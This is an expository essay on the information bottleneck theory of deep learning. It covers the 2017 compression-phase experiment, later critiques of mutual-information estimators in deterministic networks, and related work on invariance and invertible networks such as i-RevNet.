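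Suppose there are eight equally likely pictures, one for each combination of cat or dog, clear or blurred, and day or night. People always label the clear pictures correctly but get the blurred ones wrong one time in five. A statistic that records the animal and the blur is sufficient and minimal. One that also records the time of day is sufficient but not minimal. One that records only the animal isn't sufficient, because it doesn't show how reliable the label is.

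However, recording the blur takes a whole bit and adds only 0.11 bits of information about the label. A sufficient statistic must keep every such distinction, even one that adds very little information about the label.

### The bottleneck objective

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, relaxed this requirement. They looked for the summary that minimises

$$I(X;T)-\beta\,I(T;Y).$$

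The number $\beta$ sets how many bits about the input are worth recording to gain one bit about the label. The table gives both kinds of information, in bits, and the value of the objective for three choices of $\beta$.

| What $T$ records | $I(X;T)$ | $I(T;Y)$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=5$ | $\beta=12$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | −1.66 | −5.37 |
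| Animal and blur | 2 | 0.64 | 1.36 | −1.20 | −5.67 |
| Animal, blur and time of day | 3 | 0.64 | 2.36 | −0.20 | −4.67 |

With $\beta=1$, it is best to record nothing. The animal becomes worth recording at about $\beta=1.9$, and the blur at about $\beta=9.3$. Recording the time of day uses one bit and gains nothing, so no value of $\beta$ makes it worth keeping.

The theory also allows $T$ to be random, which makes these changes more gradual. At $\beta=1.6$, for instance, a very noisy record of the animal already beats recording nothing. The best random assignment of inputs $x$ to groups $t$ satisfies

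$$p(t\mid x)=\frac{p(t)}{Z(x)}\,2^{-\beta D(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid t))},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ measures, in bits, how poorly a group's label probabilities fit those of the input. A blurred cat has a divergence of 0.06 from a group of cats and 1.97 from a group of dogs. With these two groups and $\beta=5$, it ends up among the dogs about once in 700 times. The groups' label probabilities depend in turn on which inputs join them, so an algorithm has to update the assignments and the groups alternately until they stop changing.

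Older theories of lossy compression required someone to decide in advance which errors matter. Tishby and colleagues instead used a second variable, the target, to determine this. A transcript of speech has far less entropy than the sound wave, so if the target is the words, a summary can drop most of the sound. If the target is the speaker's identity, the summary has to keep different features.

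### Layers as successive summaries

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied this idea to neural networks. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer alone, so the layers form a chain,

$$Y\to X\to T_1\to T_2\to\dots\to\hat Y,$$

that ends in the prediction $\hat Y$. By the data processing inequality, neither $I(X;T)$ nor $I(T;Y)$ can increase along this chain. Training should therefore find layers that drop as much as possible of the first and as little as possible of the second.

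The information plane has $I(X;T)$ on the horizontal axis and $I(T;Y)$ on the vertical axis, and each layer is a single point. The same plot can show networks with quite different architectures. The best achievable points form a curve with slope $1/\beta$, which flattens towards the right because each additional bit about the input reveals less about the label. In the picture example, the first bit gives 0.53 bits about the label and the second only 0.11.

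Tishby and Zaslavsky propose that going deeper into a network is like lowering $\beta$. An early layer might record the animal and the blur, and a later one only the animal. They conjecture that layers are best placed just past the values of $\beta$ at which the optimal summary changes structure, as it does in the example when the blur becomes worth recording. They also argue that generalisation requires compression, because a finite sample gives poor estimates for a representation with many distinct values.

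The 2015 paper contains no experiments, and it says there is no reason to believe that existing training algorithms reach the optimal point. Two years later, Tishby and a doctoral student, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, reported that training brought a small network close to that point.

### The 2017 experiment

Calculating mutual information exactly requires the full probability distribution of inputs and labels. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby therefore invented a task small enough to list every case (*Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, 2017). Each input has 12 bits, one for each of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere. They treated the 4,096 possible patterns as equally likely, so the input has an entropy of 12 bits.

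The label is yes or no, and its probabilities don't change when the pattern is rotated on the sphere. The 4,096 patterns form 64 families, each containing patterns that are rotations of one another. The family takes at most 6 bits to record and is enough to predict the label as well as possible, so an ideal network could discard at least half of the input's information without making worse predictions. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby chose the labeling rule so that both labels were about equally common and the input determined the label almost completely, with $I(X;Y)\approx0.99$ bits.

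Their networks were fully connected, so every neuron received all the outputs of the previous layer. The hidden neurons used the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The paper's text gives layer widths of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. For the plotted networks, *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (Alomrani, 2021) instead gives 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1, which matches the 282 connections that Quanta Magazine reports. Training used stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. The training objective did not reward compression.

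To measure information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each neuron's output range into 30 equal bins. A layer with two neurons then has 900 possible cells. They ran all 4,096 patterns through the network and counted how many fell into each cell. If every pattern has its own cell, the estimate of $I(X;T)$ is 12 bits, and if the patterns spread evenly over 64 cells, it is 6 bits. Counting the labels within each cell gives $I(T;Y)$. The count includes patterns outside the training set, so $I(T;Y)$ reflects how well the layer would support predictions on new cases.

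They repeated the training 50 times, with new random weights and a new random selection of training patterns each time. With 85% of the patterns for training, the layers followed similar paths in all 50 runs:

- At the start, the deeper layers had little information about the label.
- Over the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training set), information about the label rose quickly.
- For most of the remaining 9,000 or so epochs, information about the input slowly fell, while information about the label continued to rise.

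The final positions were close together across runs, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby report that they lay on or near the theoretical curve.

Training on only 5% of the patterns, about 205, produced much the same early rise, but the later phase also removed much of the information about the label. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attribute this to overfitting and suggest stopping training early. Even in the original experiment, compression helped only when there were enough examples to identify the irrelevant information.

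Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also compared networks with different numbers of hidden layers. According to Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, the last hidden layer of the deepest network held the most information about the label after about 400 epochs, and the shallowest network never reached that level. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded that the main benefit of depth is faster training.

### From gradient noise to compression

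The gradient of the error shows how to change each weight to reduce the error. Every batch gives a slightly different gradient, so one can compare the average over batches with the spread around it. For the weights $W$ of one layer and the error $L$, the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\frac{\big\|\,\mathrm{mean}(\partial L/\partial W)\,\big\|}{\big\|\,\mathrm{std}(\partial L/\partial W)\,\big\|}.$$

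Early in training, different batches give similar gradients, so the average gradient is large relative to the variation between batches. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby call this the drift phase. Once the training error is small, the average gradient nearly vanishes and the variation between batches dominates, which they call the diffusion phase. In their network, the change came at around epoch 350, about when the layers' information about the input began to fall.

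Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argue that gradient noise causes the fall in $I(X;T)$, the information that the layer $T$ holds about the input $X$. During diffusion the weights wander at random, but whenever they start to raise the training error, the gradient pushes them back. Such a random walk eventually spreads out as widely as the limit on the error allows. They infer that the uncertainty about the input given the layer, $H(X\mid T)$, also grows as large as that limit allows. Since $I(X;T)=H(X)-H(X\mid T)$ and $H(X)$ is fixed, $I(X;T)$ must then fall.

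Quanta Magazine illustrates the idea with photographs of dogs, some with houses in the background. Some batches strengthen the link between houses and dogs and others weaken it, so the network loses the link over many batches.

The weak step is the inference that a random walk of the weights increases $H(X\mid T)$. The walk spreads the weights over many possible networks, but $H(X\mid T)$ measures the uncertainty about $X$ given $T$ in a single network, which need not increase as the weights spread. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note that the paper gives no rigorous derivation.

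For a thesis, Shwartz-Ziv varied the batch size and found a roughly linear relation between when compression started and when the signal-to-noise ratio dropped. This fits the explanation, but the training error levelling off could cause both. Removing the noise is a better test. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy report that later researchers did this by training the same tanh network with each gradient computed from all the examples at once, and the measured compression looked much the same.

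Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also concluded from the diffusion argument that interpreting single neurons is pointless, since many different random networks do equally well. The layer-rotation experiments that count against the rainbow model also count against this conclusion.

### Three separate premises

The account combines three claims:

- Training has a short fitting phase, in which layers gain information about the label, followed by a long compression phase, in which they lose information about the input.
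- Noise in the gradients causes the compression.
- The compression causes good generalisation.

Each claim could be true without the next. A network might compress for reasons other than noise, or generalise well for reasons other than compression. Of these claims, the 2017 experiment most directly supports the two phases, though it tested only one kind of small network on one artificial task. Quanta Magazine reports that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw the same phases, with an even sharper transition, in later runs with about 330,000 connections on MNIST digits.

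Tishby made stronger claims in 2018. In the lecture abstract *Information Theory of Deep Learning*, he promised to prove that, for large networks, the two information values of the last hidden layer completely determine the accuracy and the number of examples needed. In *The Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Neural Networks*, he called deep networks "provably optimal universal learning machines". That claim covers only problems in which an optimal description can be built in stages, by adding detail to a coarse summary without waste.

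*On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* disputed all three premises in the same year. Researchers have continued to use the framework. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) compares the two phases with grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) applies the framework to language models. But *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) still calls the evidence for a compression phase inconclusive, because the results depend on the activation function and the method of estimating mutual information.

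### What it would explain about a convolutional network

If all three premises held for CNNs, they would explain how a network becomes invariant to changes that nobody specified. Suppose an object is equally likely to appear at any of 16 positions, whatever its class. Its position then gives 4 bits of information about the input and none about the label. Gradient noise would gradually remove those bits, along with information about backgrounds, lighting and the style of a chair. The scattering transform can only remove variation that its designer anticipated, and Mallat's hypothesis about learned symmetries doesn't explain how training would find them. The information bottleneck account would explain this, and also why a network with more weights than training images can still generalise.

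The information bottleneck account would not explain why convolution helps. Since mutual information ignores the arrangement of pixels, the optimal curve is the same for a CNN and a fully connected network. The two mutual information values also don't show which information a layer has lost. In the 2017 experiment, for example, a fall in $I(X;T)$ doesn't by itself show that the network discarded the pattern's orientation on the sphere.

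Alomrani raises a further objection for networks such as ResNets, whose shortcut connections carry information around some layers. Those layers don't form a chain, so they aren't bottlenecks. But each block of layers computes its output from the previous block's output alone, so the blocks still form a chain and the objection applies only within blocks.

The founding experiment used neither a convolutional network nor images. Tishby and Zaslavsky mention convolution only in passing, as a way of building symmetries into the weights. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the first information bottleneck analysis of the CNN VGG16 on CIFAR-10 appeared in 2023. The original measurement method would not have worked on such a network. Even the small 14×14 example network has 288 numbers after its first pooling step, and dividing each into 30 bins would give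 about $10^{425}$ cells. Almost every image would fall into its own cell, so the estimate of $I(X;T)$ would hardly change during training, whatever the network learned.

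## What mutual information measures in a deterministic network

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's estimates depended on dividing each neuron's range into 30 bins, but the network's layers pass on numbers at the computer's full precision. The network is also deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. In such a network, the true $I(X;T)$ is usually either infinite or constant throughout training, so a falling estimate must reflect something other than a fall in the true $I(X;T)$.

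### Infinite or constant

Suppose the input $X$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a neuron's output $T$ strictly increases with $X$. Then $T$ determines $X$ exactly, including its first $k$ binary digits, which carry $k$ bits. By the data processing inequality, the mutual information $I(X;T)$ is at least $k$ bits. This holds for every $k$, so $I(X;T)$ is infinite.

Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, prove that the mutual information between a network's input and a layer's output is infinite for almost every choice of weights, provided part of the input distribution is continuous. Their theorem covers tanh, the sigmoid and the leaky rectifier, which gives negative inputs a small slope instead of setting them to zero. The information is infinite even if a narrow layer doesn't determine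 the whole input, because a single continuously varying number is enough to make it so.

The ordinary rectifier is an exception because it can map a range of inputs to a single value. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 0.3 or between 0.7 and 1, with equal probability, and a network computes $\rho(x-0.4)-\rho(x-0.6)$. Its output is 0 for the first group and 0.2 for the second, so it carries 1 bit of information about the input. If training moves the ramp so that it starts at 0.2, inputs between 0.2 and 0.3 produce a continuous range of outputs and the mutual information becomes infinite.

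In practice, researchers have a finite dataset of $N$ examples. If they treat these as the only possible inputs, all equally likely, then $I(X;T)=\log_2 N$ unless two examples give exactly the same output, which rarely happens. That is 12 bits for the 4,096 patterns of the 2017 experiment and 13.3 bits for the 10,000 test images of MNIST. The layer also keeps all the information about the label, so neither coordinate in the information plane changes during training.

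Andrew Saxe and colleagues confirmed this in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* by repeating the 2017 measurement with bins as fine as the computer's precision. The information stayed at 12 bits in most layers throughout training. It fell only in the last and narrowest layers near the end, when some tanh outputs were so close to −1 or 1 that the computer rounded them to the same number. The long compression phase in the original experiment was therefore not a true fall in $I(X;T)$.

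The same problem affects training a deterministic network on the bottleneck objective. Amjad and Geiger point out that the objective is either infinite or piecewise constant, so its gradient gives no direction for changing the weights.

### The same points in wider bins

A binning estimate is the entropy of the bin counts, so it depends on how far apart the points are. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) illustrates this with 512 data points from four equally common classes. A layer of two neurons places each class in its own cluster. The table gives the estimates in bits for different bin sizes.

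| Bins | Estimate of $I(X;T)$ | Estimate of $I(Y;T)$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly one for each point | 9 | 2 |
| About four for each cluster | 4 | 2 |
| One for each cluster | 2 | 2 |
| One for almost all the points | 0 | 0 |

The true value of $I(X;T)$ for this dataset is 9 bits in every row. Shrinking the layer's outputs or pulling the points of each class together has the same effect as widening the bins. Either change can look like a loss of information even though every point still has its own distinct output. Geiger calls these effects geometric compression.

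Binning estimates can violate the data processing inequality. Geiger describes a network in which a layer of 2 neurons feeds a layer of 12, and the estimated information about the input is higher in the 12-neuron layer throughout training. The estimate is higher because the wider layer has more cells over which its points can spread.

### Added noise and kernels

Another way to get a finite number is to add Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ of variance $\sigma^2$ to the layer's outputs during the analysis and estimate $I(X;T+\varepsilon)$. A common kernel estimate, which is an upper bound on this quantity, uses only the distances between the outputs $t_i$:

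$$-\frac1N\sum_i\log_2\Big(\frac1N\sum_j e^{-\|t_i-t_j\|^2/2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

For two inputs, the formula gives 0 bits if their outputs coincide, 0.32 bits if they are $\sigma$ apart and 0.98 bits if they are $3\sigma$ apart. The noise level acts like the bin width. For Geiger's 512 points, the estimate is near 9 bits when the noise is much smaller than the gaps between points. It is near 2 bits when the noise blurs each cluster but leaves the clusters separate, and near 0 when the noise is much larger than the distances between all the points.

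Badly chosen noise can also distort the vertical axis, which shows the estimated information about the label. Geiger cites a network that classified about 97% of MNIST digits correctly, although a kernel estimate put the information about the label in its last layer at only about 1 bit. With ten equally common digits, that accuracy requires at least 3 bits. The noise was probably too large for the scale of the outputs.

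Noise also makes the estimate depend on details that don't affect the network's predictions. Saxe and colleagues consider a linear network that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$. If the input is Gaussian with variance 1, the hidden layer's information about the input, after adding Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, is $\tfrac12\log_2(1+w_1^2/\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma=1$ and $w_1=16$, this is about 4 bits. Dividing $w_1$ by 16 and multiplying $w_2$ by 16 leaves every prediction unchanged but reduces the information to 0.5 bits. The same rescaling also preserves the predictions of a network of rectifiers. Two networks that generalise identically can therefore be far apart in the information plane.

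### One neuron with a growing weight

Saxe and colleagues traced the compression in the 2017 experiment to the tanh function, using a model with a single hidden neuron. The input $X$ is Gaussian with variance 1, and the neuron multiplies it by a weight $w$ and then applies its activation function. The next table gives the information in bits, using 30 equal bins between −1 and 1 for tanh and bins of the same width for the rectifier.

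| Weight $w$ | tanh | Rectifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 6.8 |

With a small weight, tanh is almost linear and its outputs occupy only a few central bins. As the weight grows, the outputs spread over all 30 bins. With a very large weight, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1, so the binned output gives little more than the sign of the input, which is 1 bit. The rectifier maps half the inputs to zero at any weight, but the outputs for the other half spread over more bins as the weight grows.

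Networks usually start with small weights that grow during training, so the measured information in a tanh neuron can go through the whole rise and fall. When Saxe and colleagues reran the 2017 experiment with the original code, the tanh network compressed. When they used rectifiers instead, with 100 bins covering the full range of activity during training, the information in the rectifier layers only increased. Kernel and nearest-neighbour estimates also showed compression with tanh but not with rectifiers. The softsign function, which levels off at both ends more slowly than tanh, produced modest compression, and a smooth version of the rectifier produced none.

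The tanh result also depends on where the bins are. Saxe and colleagues spaced them evenly along the neuron's input instead of its output, which made the output bins much narrower near −1 and 1. Most layers then showed no compression. But the rising curve for rectifiers is no more reliable as a measure of information, because growing outputs spread over more bins of a fixed width. Both curves follow the scale and shape of the outputs, so comparing them doesn't establish that rectifier networks retain more information than tanh networks.

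Saxe and colleagues trained a tanh network on full batches, which removes gradient noise, and it still compressed. Their rectifier networks went through the same drop in the signal-to-noise ratio of their gradients without compressing. The diffusion phase described in the original paper is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the measured compression.

### A task with irrelevant inputs

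These results seem to conflict with the idea that a network should ignore irrelevant inputs. Saxe and colleagues tested this with a linear network that had 100 inputs, of which only 30 affected the target. Because the network was linear and its inputs were Gaussian, they could calculate the information exactly after adding noise of variance 1 to the hidden layer for the analysis.

The layer's total information about the input did not fall. Its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while its information about the 30 relevant ones increased. The network was therefore discarding irrelevant detail while it learned the task, with no separate compression phase, but this was not visible in the total. This result is closer to the evidence needed to support the information bottleneck account than the curves in the 2017 paper, because it shows what the network discarded.

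Even here, the fall in mutual information depends on the noise added for the analysis. The network reduces the weights on the irrelevant inputs until this noise hides their effect. Without the noise, a hidden layer with an invertible weight matrix would still preserve every input exactly, however small the weights. The network makes the irrelevant signals smaller, which matters if later layers can't pick them up or real noise hides them.

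### Replies and adaptive estimators

Binning can be defended as a way to measure a representation's complexity, rather than to estimate the true information. Saxe and colleagues accept that it can measure complexity, an idea they trace to Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's paper. A representation that uses few bins may, for instance, be easier to describe or more robust to noise. But the networks in question contain no such noise, and Saxe and colleagues found it unclear whether this kind of robustness affects generalisation.

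Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell gave a different reply in 2019, arguing that fixed bins are unsuitable for networks whose outputs keep growing. They used estimators that adapt to each layer at every epoch. According to Geiger, one version placed the bin edges at percentiles of the layer's activity, so bins were narrower where outputs were common. Another scaled the added noise to the layer's largest output.

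They found compression in some rectifier networks, but not on average over random starting weights. Depending on those weights, the estimated information could rise then fall, fall then rise, only rise, or stay the same. Rectifier networks did compress when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. These results count against the claim that only functions like tanh can show compression, and against the claim that fitting is regularly followed by compression.

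An adaptive scale rules out one geometric explanation, because shrinking all the outputs by the same factor no longer changes the estimate. Clustering can still lower it. If bin edges at the percentiles put equal numbers of points in every bin of each neuron, the entropy of each neuron's binned output stays fixed. The entropy of the whole layer can then fall only if its neurons become more dependent on one another, as they would if points from the same class moved together. (With rectifiers the bins can't be exactly equal, because many outputs are tied at zero.)

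With Alexander Alemi, Shwartz-Ziv also studied infinite collections of infinitely wide networks, each trained from different random weights. For any one input, the outputs across the collection follow a Gaussian distribution, and this randomness makes the information finite. Geiger reports that their experiments on a regression task showed no compression. When the networks overfitted, their information about the input increased and their information about the target fell. This supports the view that the information plane can reveal overfitting, but not the original claim of a compression phase.

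### Networks with their own noise

In 2019 Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues avoided the problem by adding Gaussian noise to every neuron's output during both training and use, so each layer receives the noisy outputs of the one before. The mutual information is then finite and satisfies the data processing inequality. When noise is added only for the analysis, by contrast, later layers never receive it.

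According to Geiger's summary of their findings, the information about the input could fall and rise again several times in a noisy version of the small 2017 network. When it was low, the outputs formed tight clusters. Over training, outputs from the same class became much closer to each other than to outputs from other classes. A penalty that kept the rows of each weight matrix perpendicular and of equal length prevented the compression, even with tanh neurons.

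Two inputs of the same class can be distinguished by their outputs if those outputs are far apart relative to the noise. When the outputs are close together, the noise makes them hard to distinguish, so the layer carries less information about the input but still identifies the class. Clustering can therefore cause a real loss of information in a network with built-in noise of fixed size.

The entropy of the binned outputs changed in a similar way to the true information in these noisy networks. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that binning is a reasonable way to track clustering, including in deterministic networks, and that researchers should focus on clustering. But clustering does not cause the same loss of information in a deterministic network, because there is no noise to make nearby outputs hard to tell apart.

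Researchers can sometimes calculate mutual information without an estimator. Geiger describes a network whose neurons each switch on with a probability set by their inputs. Nguyen and Choi trained it on the 2017 task, computed the exact values, and found that information about both the input and the label rose throughout training, with no compression phase. These neurons are very different from tanh neurons, so the result doesn't settle what deterministic networks do, but it shows that the two phases are not a general consequence of training.

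### One plot, several quantities

Geiger reviewed 20 studies of the information plane. Six observed compression, five did not, and nine had mixed results. The studies used different networks and data, but even similar studies disagreed. Saxe and colleagues found no compression in a rectifier network with layers of 1,024, 20, 20 and 20 neurons trained on MNIST. Noshad and colleagues found compression in the same architecture trained on the same data, using an estimator that combines binning with random hashing. The two studies also used different training algorithms, so the estimator may not be the only cause.

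Geiger concludes that information planes from different estimators aren't directly comparable, even though their axes have the same labels. In deterministic networks, the mutual information is infinite, so the compression in these plots can't be a fall in its true value. In most cases, clustering or shrinking of a layer's outputs could explain it. Weight decay tends to shrink the outputs, and activation functions that level off at both ends make clusters more likely. The link to geometry is less clear for some estimators, such as those that estimate a layer's information by training another network to reconstruct the image.

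The information plane can still summarise a layer's geometry in two numbers, provided that researchers report the scale of the bins or noise and interpret the numbers with that scale in mind. Direct measurements of distances within and between classes would often be easier to interpret.

### A bottleneck based on synergy

A recent attempt to repair the theory replaces the quantity on the horizontal axis. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, build on synergy, the information that several inputs give jointly but not separately. For $N$ inputs, where $X^i$ is one input and $X^{-i}$ is all the others, they define it as

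$$I(X;Y)-\frac1N\sum_i\big(I(X^{-i};Y)+I(X^i;Y)\big).$$

Suppose there are two random binary inputs. If the label is 1 exactly when they differ, neither input alone gives any information about the label, and the synergy is 1 bit. If the label equals the first input, the average in the formula is 1 bit and the synergy is zero.

Their complexity term is proportional to a similar average, with the label replaced by a variable $Q$ that combines the network's output with the label and gives more weight to pairs that occur together more often than chance. When the complexity term falls, single inputs, or all inputs but one, reveal less about $Q$. On the 2017 task, it fell during training for all five activation functions tested, including the rectifier, whereas the standard measure fell only for tanh.

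Westphal and colleagues prove that their objective is an upper bound on the original one if training accuracy is perfect, so that $Q$ and the network's output both equal the label. That assumption fails during most of the period in which they observe compression. The new term also involves only the network's inputs and outputs, so it gives a single curve for the whole network and can't show what each hidden layer discards.

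Westphal and colleagues acknowledge that the new term also becomes infinite when one input, or all the other inputs together, determines a continuous target. Infinite values are likely to be common with images. If a classifier has ten continuous outputs, knowing every pixel except one still confines those outputs to a curve, which should make the information infinite without binning.

Westphal and colleagues' main results use binning. For ResNets on CIFAR-10, they reduced each image to 50 numbers and divided the range of each number into 30 bins. Removing one number leaves 49, and with 5,000 images, almost every image probably still has its own combination of bins. The estimate of $I(X^{-i};Q)$ is then the entropy of the binned $Q$, which falls when the outputs cluster. Westphal and colleagues could not interpret the ResNet results from two other estimators. The new measure may be useful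 for studying how inputs combine, but these experiments don't show that it removes the dependence on the estimator.

### When clustering and information disagree

If compression in most information planes is geometric, geometry might serve as a proxy for information in networks where both are well defined. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) tested this on about 500 trained models, including CNNs and transformers, in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*.

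Half of their experimental set-ups used Gaussian dropout, which multiplies each number in a layer by a random factor with a mean of 1. The noise disappears wherever the original number is zero, so it is not obvious that the mutual information is finite. They prove that it is finite for smooth activation functions such as tanh, extending an earlier proof for rectifiers. The proof depends mainly on showing that the average of $\log|f(X)|$ is finite, where $f(X)$ is the number before the noise. Near the zeros of $f$, $|f(X)|$ is at least a constant times some power of the distance to the nearest zero, so its logarithm goes to minus infinity slowly enough for the average to stay finite.

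The other set-ups used networks that learn how much noise to add to each representation. Their training objective penalises information about the input beyond what the label provides, and a parameter $\beta$ sets the weight given to accuracy. In the dropout networks, Adilova and colleagues kept the noise fixed and added a term to the objective that encouraged or discouraged clustering. They measured clustering by dividing the spread within classes by the squared distance between class averages, so a small value means tight clusters.

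Adilova and colleagues found that, overall, models with tighter clusters tended to have more information about the input, whereas earlier work had suggested they should have less. The clustering measure is lower for tighter clusters, and its rank correlation with the information on training data was −0.75 for the networks with learned noise and −0.46 for the dropout networks.

The size of the noise can explain this. Suppose the outputs for one class have a Gaussian spread $s$ before the network adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Each output carries $\tfrac12\log_2(1+s^2/\sigma^2)$ bits about which image of the class the network received. With $s=1$ and $\sigma=10$, the noisy cluster is wide and each output carries 0.007 bits. With $s=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.01$, the cluster is about a hundred times narrower, but each output carries 3.3 bits. In the networks with learned noise, a larger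 $\beta$ went with higher accuracy, tighter clusters and more information, as one would expect if training reduced the noise to improve accuracy.

This doesn't contradict Goldfeld and colleagues, who followed individual networks through training with noise of a fixed size. Adilova and colleagues compared finished networks, only some of which had noise that could adjust. With dropout, the noise scales with the outputs, so shrinking all the outputs uniformly doesn't remove information.

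The correlation also varied across three dropout configurations (−0.54, 0.27 and 0.37). Adilova and colleagues suspect that differences in how well the networks generalise affect both quantities. They warn that the results depend on their estimators, since information in such high-dimensional representations is hard to estimate even when it is finite. On one set of ResNet-18 models, a second estimator gave similar results apart from two outliers, while a third barely converged.

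## Whether invariance requires discarding information

An image's class doesn't indicate where the object is, so a classifier has to discard the object's position somewhere between the pixels and the output. According to the information bottleneck account, the hidden layers should discard it. The scattering transform reduces the effect of small shifts while keeping most of an image's detail, which suggests that the hidden layers might not need to discard the position.

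### From minimality to invariance

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, derive invariance from a loss of information. They define a nuisance $N$ as anything that affects the image but has no mutual information with the label, such as position when every class is equally likely to appear everywhere. A representation $T$ is invariant to $N$ if $I(T;N)=0$. Their argument has three premises:

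- The nuisance is independent of the label, so $I(Y;N)=0$.
- The representation is sufficient, so $I(T;Y)=I(X;Y)$.
- The representation depends on the label and the nuisance only through the image.

By the third premise and the data processing inequality, $T$ has at most as much information about the label and the nuisance together as it has about the image. Splitting the joint information into two parts gives

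$$I(T;N)+I(T;Y\mid N)=I(T;Y,N)\le I(X;T).$$

The first premise implies that $I(T;Y\mid N)\ge I(T;Y)$. Knowing $N$ alone leaves the uncertainty about the label unchanged, while knowing it in addition to $T$ can only reduce what uncertainty remains. By the second premise, $I(T;Y)$ equals $I(X;Y)$, so

$$I(T;N)\le I(X;T)-I(X;Y).$$

The right-hand side is the information that the layer has about the image beyond what the label requires. Suppose there are eight equally likely pictures, one by day and one by night for each of four classes. A layer that records the exact picture has 3 bits of information about the image. Identifying the class takes 2 bits, so the layer can also contain 1 bit about the time of day. A layer that records only the class has just those 2 bits, so it can't contain any information about the time of day.

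Achille and Soatto also prove a near-converse. Any image can be written as a function of its label and a single nuisance variable that is independent of the label and contains the rest of the information in the image. If images were single numbers, this nuisance could be the image's rank within its class. For this nuisance, the two sides of the bound differ by at most $H(Y\mid X)$, which is zero when the image determines the label. In that case, a sufficient representation is invariant to every nuisance exactly when it is minimal.

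If the image doesn't fully determine the label, even a minimal representation can depend on a nuisance. For example, blur is a nuisance by this definition if it is equally common in pictures of cats and dogs. But if people mislabel blurred pictures more often, a sufficient representation must record the blur.

For a single nuisance $N$, the condition $I(T;N)=0$ is also weaker than requiring $T$ to stay the same when the input moves. Suppose each photograph shows one of two cats, on the left or the right, with all four cases equally likely. Let $T$ be 1 if the first cat is on the left or the second is on the right, and 0 otherwise. Then $T$ is independent of the cat's position $N$, but moving either cat to the other side changes $T$.

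Pooling and noise can both limit how much information one layer passes to the next. Achille and Soatto show that if the last layer is still sufficient, it is at least as insensitive to nuisances as every earlier layer. In one experiment, they trained a noisy network to recognise 40 attributes of faces, penalising the information its weights stored about the training data. A second network then generated faces from this network's representation. With a stronger penalty, the generated faces kept the original hair colour and expression but had new backgrounds and hairstyles. This fits the theory, although the second network may also have failed to use details that the representation still contained.

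### When the bound is infinite

The bound is only useful if $I(X;T)$ is finite. In a deterministic network with continuous inputs, $I(X;T)$ is usually infinite, so the bound allows a layer to have any amount of information about position. Treating a finite dataset as the whole distribution doesn't help much, because $I(X;T)$ is then usually constant. For the MNIST test images, $I(X;T)$ is 13.3 bits, of which the label accounts for about 3.3, so the bound is 10 bits both before and after training.

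Achille and Soatto avoid this problem by adding noise to the network, so their conclusions don't directly apply to an ordinary deterministic CNN. Even with noise, the theorem shows only that a minimal representation is as invariant as possible, not that an accurate classifier needs minimal hidden layers.

### A network with an exact inverse

Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, tested this by building a CNN that loses nothing before its final pooling step. Each block splits its input into two halves, $a$ and $b$, and computes

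$$(a,b)\mapsto(b,\;a+F(b)),$$

where $F$ is a stack of convolutions and rectifiers. Given an output $(c,d)$, the inputs are $b=c$ and $a=d-F(c)$. The function $F$ doesn't need an inverse, because the block passes on $b$ itself. For instance, if $F$ is a rectifier and the input is $(5,-2)$, the output is $(-2,5)$. The rectifier has turned −2 into 0, but −2 is still there in the first half. To shrink the grid without losing anything, the network moves the four values in each 2×2 block into four separate channels.

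| Network | Invertible before the final pooling | Weights (millions) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | No | 26 | 75.3 |
| RevNet, a partly reversible ResNet | No | 28 | 74.8 |
| i-RevNet with extra channels | Yes | 181 | 75.3 |
| i-RevNet of constant size | Yes | 29 | 73.3 |

The constant-size version has 150,528 numbers in every layer, as many as the image. The final pooling averages over a 7×7 grid and leaves 3,072 numbers. This version is 2 points less accurate than ResNet-50, though Jacobsen and colleagues did little tuning and expected to narrow the gap. *i-RevNet* therefore shows that a network can classify ImageNet images well without losing information in its convolutional layers. A different reversible design, in *Reversible Column Networks* (2022), later reached 82.2% accuracy with 30 million weights, though better training methods probably account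 for much of the improvement.

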